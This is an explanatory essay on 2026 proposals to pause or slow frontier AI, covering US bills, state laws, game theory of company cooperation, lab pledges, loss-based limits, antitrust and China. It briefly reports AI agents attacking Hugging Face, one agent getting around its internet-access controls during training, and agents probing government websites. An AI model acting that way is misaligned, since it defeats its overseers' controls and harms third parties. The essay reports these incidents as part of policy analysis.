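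The Sanders–Casar bill is the only one in Congress that would make companies stop developing advanced AI across the board. According to Scripps News, developers would also need a federal charter, would have to open their systems, staff and facilities to regulators, and could have to surrender forbidden technology for destruction. Some current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns against the same dangers, did not. Its head, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". If the sponsors can't win over a group like that, they will struggle to find 11 Republican senators.

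Few politicians have publicly backed a halt to AI development itself. Sanders and Casar have, and Khanna wants a temporary ban on recursive self-improvement. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic senator-elect from Michigan, also favors a pause on development, according to the Center for AI Safety, which says most such support comes from newly elected progressives. His Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, had backed a moratorium on data centers. Both candidates therefore wanted to restrict the industry, but only El-Sayed's pause would have applied to frontier models.

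### What the president objects to

Trump gave his reasons in a social media post on 14 September, which *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) links to. He called the idea that AI would take over the world or destroy humanity a hoax, and compared it to the investigations and impeachments he had faced. He predicted that AI and data centers would be the "Greatest Economic Development Engine in History", bigger than oil or the internet. He complained that Google wanted to build a plant in Finland because American permits were too hard to get, and said that China's president, Xi Jinping, would not stand in AI's way. At the United Nations the following week, he said that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", and that the United States was leading China by a lot.

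These are three separate arguments, and different evidence would weaken each one. If Trump thinks the danger is invented, a serious accident could change his mind. The argument about China would weaken if Xi agreed to limits, and the two governments agreed to a dialogue on AI later that month. The economic argument is the hardest to answer because he wants the growth whether or not anyone else slows down.

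In the same post, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. AI leaders may do so because they believe their own warnings, or because they expect the rules to hurt their competitors more. As a senator, Vice President JD Vance warned that premature regulation could protect established companies (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Even if Vance was right about the companies' motives, that would not be evidence for or against their models being dangerous.

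The president has taken some steps on AI. In June he signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 29 September he announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments by the heads of leading AI companies, including Musk. Under the accord, companies run their own safeguards, bring in external auditors and involve their boards in oversight. Franzen cites a Semafor report that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, started the discussions and circulated language that ended up in the accord.

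None of those commitments limits how capable a model may be or how quickly a company may build the next one. The accord also created no statutory regulator, so the government has no new way to make a signatory keep its commitments. An auditor might find a danger and persuade a board to stop a project, which would be useful, but the decision would remain with the company. The text leaves room for later legislation. For now, opponents of a pause can cite the accord when voters ask what Washington is doing.

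### Working under a veto

Wiblin identifies four things Congress can do even if Trump rejects every strong AI bill. The first is to pass narrow measures that both parties like, some of which he thinks could win 70 to 90 votes in the Senate. He expects majorities in both parties for tighter controls on chip exports to China and for enforcement against smuggling. He is less sure about whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports to Congress, and kill switches. Most of these measures would not slow American developers. Export controls would slow Chinese developers, and a kill switch can stop a running system but doesn't prevent anyone from training a better one.

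One of Wiblin's examples could slow AI companies a great deal. He thinks China may well be stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, from American companies. Congress could require companies to fix this before they train more powerful models. That would in effect be a conditional halt, and it would appeal to people who care more about China than about loss of control. Even Trump might sign it, since he wants to keep the American lead. How long the halt lasted would depend on the security standard. A company might comply within a week if the law required only a security plan, but it might have to stop for much longer if the law required protection against a determined foreign government.

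The second route is to attach AI provisions to bills the government can hardly do without, such as the annual defense bill. This makes a veto politically difficult, though not impossible. Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him. Wiblin mainly suggests funding the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the renamed U.S. AI Safety Institute, which he expects to house any federal regulation. A larger budget wouldn't slow AI development by itself, but a pause that lasts until regulators have reviewed a company's models requires staff who can review them, and hiring them takes time. In principle, Congress could also attach a halt to a defense bill, but Democrats would have to be willing to hold up military funding for it.

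Senators can also question and reject nominees for senior posts, and the Democrats need no Republican votes to do this. Wiblin considers this the least important of the four. He is right, because rejecting a nominee who opposes regulation doesn't produce one who supports it, and leaving the post empty may lead to even less regulation.

Hearings are more promising, since a committee can call witnesses and demand documents without the president's agreement. Wiblin wants company staff to answer under oath what models they are training, how much computing power they use, and whether they withheld embarrassing safety results. WilmerHale expects the new majorities to issue subpoenas, examine how companies test models before release, and ask what the administration has done about chip sales to China. Testimony could slow a company that would rather delay a model than defend it in public. It would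 probably matter more in later votes, because an engineer's testimony might persuade a member to override a veto when a newspaper story would not.

Wiblin doesn't think the four routes together are enough. He guesses that changing Trump's mind, or finding the votes to override him, will take an event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, and he urges people to draft good legislation before it happens. Congress has acted across party lines after crises before. Solender notes that it passed large infrastructure and semiconductor laws and the first major gun safety law in decades after the Capitol attack of January 2021 and during the pandemic's aftermath. The gun law is the closer comparison, because a pause would place limits on a rich industry rather than spend money.

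### California on its own

Wiblin also wants California to take "big steps immediately" as a stopgap. The president can't veto a state law, and California is unusually well placed to act because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there. California, New York and Illinois already have frontier AI safety laws. A stronger law could ban certain kinds of research in the state, or ban the sale of a model there unless its developer had met conditions.

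A California ban on sales would also apply to companies based elsewhere, since few developers would want to give up the state's customers. There is a partial legal precedent in a 2023 Supreme Court decision, which let stand a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, wherever farmers had raised them. But a sales ban would not cover models that developers use only internally, and many supporters of a pause worry about such models being used to build their successors. A ban on the research itself would cover those models, but companies might move the work to Texas or abroad. California could probably delay the leading companies, but it is much less likely to be able to stop them for years.

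The Cato Institute objects that state laws on safety and model development can become national policy in practice, so that legislators in California or New York decide for people who never elected them. The objection is fair on democratic grounds, but this national effect is also why supporters of a pause are interested in state laws.

States have shown they can restrict data centers quickly and drop the restrictions just as quickly. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed a statewide moratorium on building them, according to Semafor's *Republican senator rails against AI data centers*. In Texas, Greg Abbott's moratorium on approvals was over by the end of November. *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition* (Hawking, 2026) recalls that Hinojosa had called it "a scam" and predicted that he would lift it right after the election. She has promised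 a moratorium that would last until the legislature can pass protections. A governor can cancel a moratorium that they or a predecessor ordered alone, but a statute is harder to undo.

Congress could take the power away from every state at once by preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026) reports that an attempt to do this failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Trump then signed an order in December threatening to withhold some federal broadband funds from states whose AI laws his administration considered "onerous". The article cites Blair Levin, a former chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission, who expects a standoff in the new Congress in which Democrats refuse to override state laws broadly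 and Trump refuses to sign a bill that leaves them in place.

That standoff blocks federal legislation but protects the states' power to pass their own laws, so supporters of a pause should watch for a compromise. Evan Swarztrauber, another former FCC adviser, told Broadband Breakfast that preemption limited to safety testing could still pass. The package that includes the FRONTIER Act began as a draft that would preempt state laws on how companies build models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. The preemption would last three years unless Congress renewed it, and it would cover a state pause, which is a law about how companies build models. Supporters who accepted such a compromise would get federal audits but lose the option of a halt in California, possibly for the three years they consider most important.

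### The opponents' case

Opponents' first argument is that a pause would hurt economic growth. Townhall argues that Republicans who support a moratorium are giving up long-term prosperity for votes, in response to often overblown claims about electricity bills. Its view of the bills has some support. Lightman reports that the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, found in May "little evidence" that data centers were affecting rates in most of the country. The economic cost of stopping could be large because so much American investment now depends on AI. The Week quotes a New York Times view that a slower boom might cause short-term hardship but prove more sustainable. That may be right about a gradual slowdown, but a sudden halt would be harder on lenders and suppliers, and supporters of a pause should count those losses. They can still reply that losing a few years' growth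 is worth it to avoid even a modest chance of catastrophe, so the argument depends on how likely catastrophe is.

The worry about market concentration applies most strongly to the data-center bills. A ban on building data centers would favor companies that already own them, and the Cato Institute expects smaller firms to have trouble finding enough computing power. Charters, audits and approvals have a similar effect, since a company the size of Google can afford them more easily than a new one. A temporary halt only to frontier training, however, might reduce the dominance of the few leading companies while it lasted, because it would restrict them while others caught up.

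Cato also objects to the federal government deciding how towns use their land. Senator Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, supports the moratoriums that several dozen of his state's counties have adopted but thinks the federal and state governments should stay out of it. Local control is a good argument against a national ban on data centers, whose noise and water use are mostly local matters, but a weak one against a federal limit on frontier models, because a model trained in Kansas can cause harm in every state. Marshall left room for Congress to act on AI and national security.

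Fetterman's objection, that a moratorium puts China first, has the widest appeal because even people who accept everything else about the danger can find it persuasive. If American companies stop and Chinese ones continue, the United States loses its lead and the risk remains. Companies could also move abroad. The Center for AI Safety expects even a national ban on data centers to push construction into other countries, and Cato cites Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia as a sign of the pressure to build abroad.

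The export rule in the U.S. Senate bill partly addresses this problem. An American company couldn't ship its chips to Malaysia and continue its work there unless Malaysia had comparable laws. The rule would also apply to China, which would have to rely on chips it made, bought from other countries or smuggled in. That would reduce what China gained from an American halt, but allies without comparable laws would also lose their supply, and chipmakers outside the United States would have a strong incentive to replace it.

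## Whether AI companies would slow down, alone or together

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other frontier developers could each stop training larger models at any time, without a law requiring it. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, an Associated Press report (Huamani and Chan, 2026), lists the obstacles to slowing down together: competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and a president who is against it. A company that stops alone may lose customers, staff and investors to rivals that carry on, so its decision depends heavily on what it expects those rivals to do.

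### A game with two companies

In a simple model, two companies must each decide whether to pause or race without knowing the other's decision. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 4, since both are safer and neither falls behind. If both race, each gets 2. A company that pauses while its rival races gets 0. The table gives one company's payoffs. The outcome depends on whether a company that races while its rival pauses gets 3 or 5.

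| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Suppose a company's payoff is 4 if both companies pause, 3 if it races while its rival pauses, 2 if both race, and 0 if it pauses while its rival races. If it thinks its rival will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pausing is therefore better when *p* is above 2/3. Two companies that trust each other this much will both pause and not regret it, while two that don't will both race, even though each would have been better off if both had paused.

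If a company gets 5 by racing while its rival pauses, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, where *p* is the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing is worth 4*p*, which is less for any value of *p*. Both companies therefore race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by pausing. Trust doesn't help, because a company certain that its rival would pause would still race to get 5 instead of 4.

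A penalty of 2 for racing while a rival pauses can turn the second game into the first, by cutting the payoff from 5 to 3. A law that penalized all racing by 2 would do more. The payoff for racing would be 3 against a rival that pauses and 0 against one that races, so pausing would be at least as good whatever the company expected its rival to do. Checks also help, because a company that finds out within weeks that it is pausing alone can start again before it has lost much. If that raises the payoff for pausing alone from 0 to 1, a company in the first game needs only a better than even chance that its rival will pause for pausing to be the better choice.

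Fear of the technology also makes racing less attractive, since a company that wins with a system nobody can control loses along with everyone else. But both companies have to share the fear. A frightened company that knows its rival still sees a payoff of 5 will expect the rival to race, so its best response is to race too and get 2 instead of 0. This may be part of why people who sincerely fear AI keep building it.

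A pause becomes harder as the number of companies grows. Suppose a company has four rivals, each with an independent 90 percent chance of pausing, and the pause fails if even one of them keeps racing. The chance that all four pause is about 66 percent, just below the two thirds the company needs. These payoffs are invented. Real companies also choose many times and can respond to one another, which makes cooperation easier than in a single round.

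### What the companies have said

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, takes this as a market leader saying it is prepared to halt its most lucrative products on that condition. In the terms of the game, Anthropic was claiming that it would get 3 from racing alone. But a company that would get 5 also has reason to make that claim, because it gains if its rivals believe it and pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on a software developer's blog, recalls calling Anthropic's statement "a pledge that never has to be kept", since at least one rival would never agree. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic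 also planned to bring governments, researchers and rivals together over the following months to work out whether a coordinated slowdown was workable.

The employee letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance means of pacing automated AI development. Its signatories explained that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, or say what would show that they should. The blogger thezvi, who supports the letter, thinks this restraint let people sign without agreeing on how great the danger is (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Fortune (2026) suggests that the careful wording may also have reflected politics at the time. The administration had recently forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to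 delay the full release of another.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The early signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. According to a count that thezvi reproduces, about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's, though these figures rely on rough staff totals from LinkedIn. The one notable absence was Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Because a single company that keeps racing can undermine a joint slowdown, xAI's absence matters more than several hundred extra signatures from Anthropic would.

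Amodei asked for an actual slowdown in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause made little sense to him in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about deception or loss of control from the weak models of the time. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over the entire internet. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

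Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would let in outside evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do immediately, whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevented such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He said explicitly that none of this meant halting training.

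Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would admit them too. He also said that AI should advance more slowly than it could, and that pacing was worth the significant costs of monitoring and safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe). Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported a slowdown but didn't agree on how to achieve it, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, an NPR report. The report didn't list Mark Zuckerberg of Meta or Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, among the supporters. That doesn't prove they opposed a slowdown, but Meta could undermine a private agreement by staying out of it.

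When Amodei and Altman each published a new essay on 30 November, they disagreed about who should set the limits. OpenAI's essay, by Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and thresholds that developers could pass only after showing they had sufficient safeguards. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the essay relies on an agreement among laboratories and doesn't say where the first limit lies, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it. In the game, OpenAI's plan would define what counts as racing but set no penalty for it. Amodei wanted public agencies, or testers they license, to be able to block training.

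Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. The first reason depends on what others would do, so a reliable agreement could address it. The other two would apply even if every developer paused. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he wouldn't, better verification could lead Anthropic to slow down, or to pause briefly as it offered in June, but not to stop for as long as many supporters of a pause want.

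### What they have done

OpenAI paused frontier training in August after the Hugging Face breach and moved resources into safety, according to TIME's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). Axios reported that the pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning for models meant for release. In this later stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. The company began releasing Astra early in September, so the pause delayed some work without stopping its products.

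OpenAI paused again in September, suspending the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It linked the pause to an agent that got around the controls on its internet access during a training run on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its new safeguards, but gave no date. By 22 November it was publishing figures for GPT-6.2 and a newer internal model. It may have done much of the work on these models before the pause, so the figures don't show when the pause ended.

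Anthropic's delay was longer, and the company says no incident caused it. It postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to better protect the model's weights and improve alignment, or how well the model's behavior matches what people intend. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026, in Japanese) adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued. Amodei admitted that they would make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

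Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day pretraining begins. But the same post offers some evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

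Amodei argues that a six-week delay is substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay looks smaller given METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, the company would have to pause for six months of every year to return to its old pace. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, but it gives other companies little reason to fear that a short delay would ruin them.

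Releases continued after the September calls. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Ten days later it completed the largest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on a minor site, counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. But OpenAI postponed its own share offering while it worked on safety, and Anthropic held back general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Amodei says Anthropic gave up much of a lead of several months by withholding its Mythos model from February to June. The companies have accepted delays of weeks or months to particular models, but none has stopped frontier development as a whole.

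Anthropic is also testing a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend the period. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days almost too inadequate for words. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from extreme capability. Waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days in total, while Amodei's proposed law would add 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. Both totals are upper limits, because a company could keep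 using its previous model for research while it waited.

Even that may be too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) says he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and he wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. If he is right, the present measures would need to last at least ten times as long.

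### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders, such as METR staff, who work inside a company with badges, laptops and access like an employee's. Amodei wants them to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November.

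Evaluators with enough access could check Anthropic's delay, which would answer the objection that nobody can see it. They could learn when a large training run began, which model was helping researchers during the 14 days, and whether the company had relabelled capability research as safety work. A rival that trusted the evaluators would know more about whether it was pausing alone.

Outside evaluators would reveal much less about a company that refused to admit them, or about a project that an admitting company hid from them. They also couldn't certify that a model is safe, because researchers don't yet have reliable tests for that. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that until companies make their commitments definite and public, outside auditing remains "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled". thezvi reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given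 evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Like the auditors in the White House accord, evaluators can't stop a training run themselves. They might embarrass a company into stopping, but only if they are free to publish what they find.

### A limit based on pretraining loss

Evaluators can check a limit only after companies have agreed on what to measure. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which Pachocki published on 22 November, proposes pretraining loss. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast body of text. Loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually comes next, its loss over *N* tokens is

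−(1/*N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ).

OpenAI's "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss, and perplexity expresses the same quantity as a number of choices. In an example from a Japanese report by Head Topics, *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱*, a model that has narrowed the next token to ten equally likely candidates has a perplexity of 10. A model that predicted perfectly would have a perplexity of 1.

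OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and roughly 0.76 for the model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. If the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 but can't say what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to go below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One possible milestone is a replacement for the current practice of reading models' written reasoning. He set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

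Loss has one large advantage over computing power as a basis for limits, because loss also reflects improvements in methods. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, prefers loss because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. According to Anthropic's own figures, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, so a cap at that level would not have blocked them.

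However, loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, which in recent years has been a great deal. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve along with his criticisms, and compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on a general capability index that Anthropic uses internally. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

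| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. Kaplan worries that companies under a loss limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misbehavior. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report, says that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

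Companies could also cheat. Under a limit they would want a bad score, which is easier to get than a good one. Kaplan thinks a developer could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, at almost no cost. Even honest companies' scores are hard to compare, as Pachocki admits, because the companies train on different data. Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for its base model on OpenAI's test data, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol, so a common test is possible. But the test data come from OpenAI's internal code, so a model trained on more code could score better without being more capable in general, and most outsiders can't check the result.

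Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators inside the companies could run those tests, which would make it harder to fake a bad score. The two companies have given each other information that laboratories normally guard. Publishing past results is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping, but it gives them part of what they would need to verify a shared limit.

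### Whether antitrust law forbids it

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI and Google agreed not to release better products for a year, their customers might complain of such a restraint, whatever the companies' motive. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI business is now known. According to WKAR, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that the agreement will slow improvements to paid subscriptions. The companies' public statements show that they favor a slower pace, but not that they made a deal, and their continued releases suggest that any deal was weak.

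The threat of such suits may still keep companies from cooperating. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny can deter even clearly beneficial joint safety testing and information sharing. An article in Lawfare proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission clarify the law by issuing guidance. The agencies would promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, which weighs benefits against harms, rather than condemning it automatically. That would reassure companies that want to test models together, but it would do less for a joint pause, which restricts products directly. Congress would have to grant an exemption to stop private customers from suing, because agency guidance would not prevent those suits.

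Altman replies that OpenAI needs neither legislation nor an exemption to work on safety. The law restricts agreements between companies, but a company can still decide on its own to slow down. Kaplan accordingly describes Pachocki's limits as something each laboratory would adopt individually. This works for a company that will slow down whatever its rivals do. A public promise to slow down only if rivals do is riskier, because it resembles an offer, and a court might treat a rival's matching promise as acceptance. Outside evaluators could reduce the risk a little by checking compliance without passing one company's plans to another.

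A law requiring every frontier company to slow down would remove most of the problem, because the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything with each other. This is another advantage of Amodei's approach over OpenAI's, though Trump could veto such a law.

### Whether a freeze would lock in the leaders

Smaller developers object that a slowdown would protect the companies now asking for one. David Bellamy, a researcher at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, estimates that its model is about six months behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's. He told NPR that whoever has the strongest model during an industry-wide freeze will dominate the market. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that locked-out firms would have to sell themselves to a leader or close. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objects to a few powerful companies from one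 country writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

Amodei's September essay gives them some reason to worry, because it presents coordinated pacing as a way for frontier developers to do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A rule that slowed everyone equally would preserve that advantage and keep Bellamy's institute six months behind.

A cap on capability, by contrast, would hold back only the companies that had reached it. At its present pace, Bellamy's institute could catch up with today's leaders in about six months. Amodei's waiting period would also help smaller firms if it applied only to models that advance the frontier, letting those firms gain two or three months on the leaders with each new generation. Neither rule would give Cohere the leaders' customers or computing power, which its co-founder Nick Frosst counts among their advantages. But competition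 regulators could address those advantages whether or not anyone paused frontier training.

A cap would take away the advantage the leaders want to keep. In the game, it lowers their payoff from pausing together, so they would need a larger penalty or a greater fear of the technology before they agreed. The smaller firms would also have to stop when they reached the cap, but Cohere is Canadian and Bellamy's institute depends on the Emirates, so American law alone might not force them to.

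## Whether China and other states would agree

Senator Fetterman's objection that a moratorium puts China first applies to any American pause, because if China carried on, the United States would lose its lead without becoming any safer. Politicians in both parties make this argument. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Vice President Vance's fear that Americans who stopped to work on safety could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and a warning from Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, that if America falls behind China on AI, it "will fall behind everywhere".

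The objection holds only if China is racing for the same goal, can continue without American models and chips, and is likely to refuse an agreement or break one. Even then, it applies mainly to a long pause that the United States undertakes alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up with a paused United States. On that estimate, a three-month pause would leave the United States ahead but halve its lead.

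### Whether there is a race to win

Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, think "race" is the wrong word for the AI competition between the United States and China because it has no end point, whereas the space race ended when astronauts landed on the Moon. A country that got ahead in military AI would keep its advantage only until the other caught up. To make the advantage permanent, it would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research or threaten it with annihilation.

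Going faster also helps the rival. OpenAI revealed little about how it built o1, the reasoning model it released in September 2024, but the release showed other developers that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1.

*Against racing to AGI*, a paper by Leonard Dung and a co-author, argues that racing is not in a country's own interest, because it raises the risk of nuclear instability, makes safety research less likely to succeed, and might not enable the winner to dominate the losers. Dung and his co-author think cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the benefits at much lower risk.

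They argue against people such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that "the free world’s very survival" was at stake. This view doesn't depend on the race having a finish line. If AI systems sped up AI research enough, a six-month lead could grow to equal many years of progress at the earlier pace. The leader might then disable its rival's data centers before the rival could catch up.

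Arbel and Tokson reply that returns usually diminish, and that limited supplies of chips, factories and electricity would hold back even a self-improving system. They admit that some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the process used to make the most advanced chips. Those leads rest on factories and know-how, which are harder to copy than software. But AI runs on chips made with EUV machines, so part of the American lead may last longer than their argument implies.

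Nobody knows yet whether AI self-improvement will be fast enough to prove Aschenbrenner right. If it is, winning the race would be most valuable, but the risk of people losing control of AI would also be greatest. China would then have a strong reason to want a mutual halt, because it is behind.

### How much China depends on American models and chips

Chinese models are often cheaper than American ones and, by some measures, just as capable, according to the Associated Press in The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States still has an advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

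A Chinese company's ability to match an American one within a few months doesn't show how quickly it could go further by itself. A follower knows which methods work, and it can also train its model on the outputs of the leader's model, which is called distillation. Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as Arbel and Tokson report. DeepSeek's V3 model also repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT.

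If Chinese companies rely heavily on distillation, an American pause would slow them too, once they had learned what they could from existing models. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses of distillation, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much distillation contributed to their models. Chinese developers also invent their own methods. Arbel and Tokson think o1 made this easier by shifting the competition from computing power, where American companies were strongest, to algorithms.

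Chips are a bigger constraint. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, with 1.12 million, about one in eighteen, attributed to China. Chinese companies have also had access to chips in other countries, but the US government is trying to end that access. On 16 November it announced a rule requiring licenses to ship advanced American chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

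China makes some AI chips itself, but Scher and colleagues estimate that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the EUV machines used to make these chips. China could keep developing AI during an American pause, but with so few chips it would probably find it much harder to move far beyond the present frontier than to reach it. A longer pause would give China more time to build up its own chip industry. The United States would also lose less by pausing if it kept its export controls, though these are what Beijing complains about most.

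### What Beijing objects to

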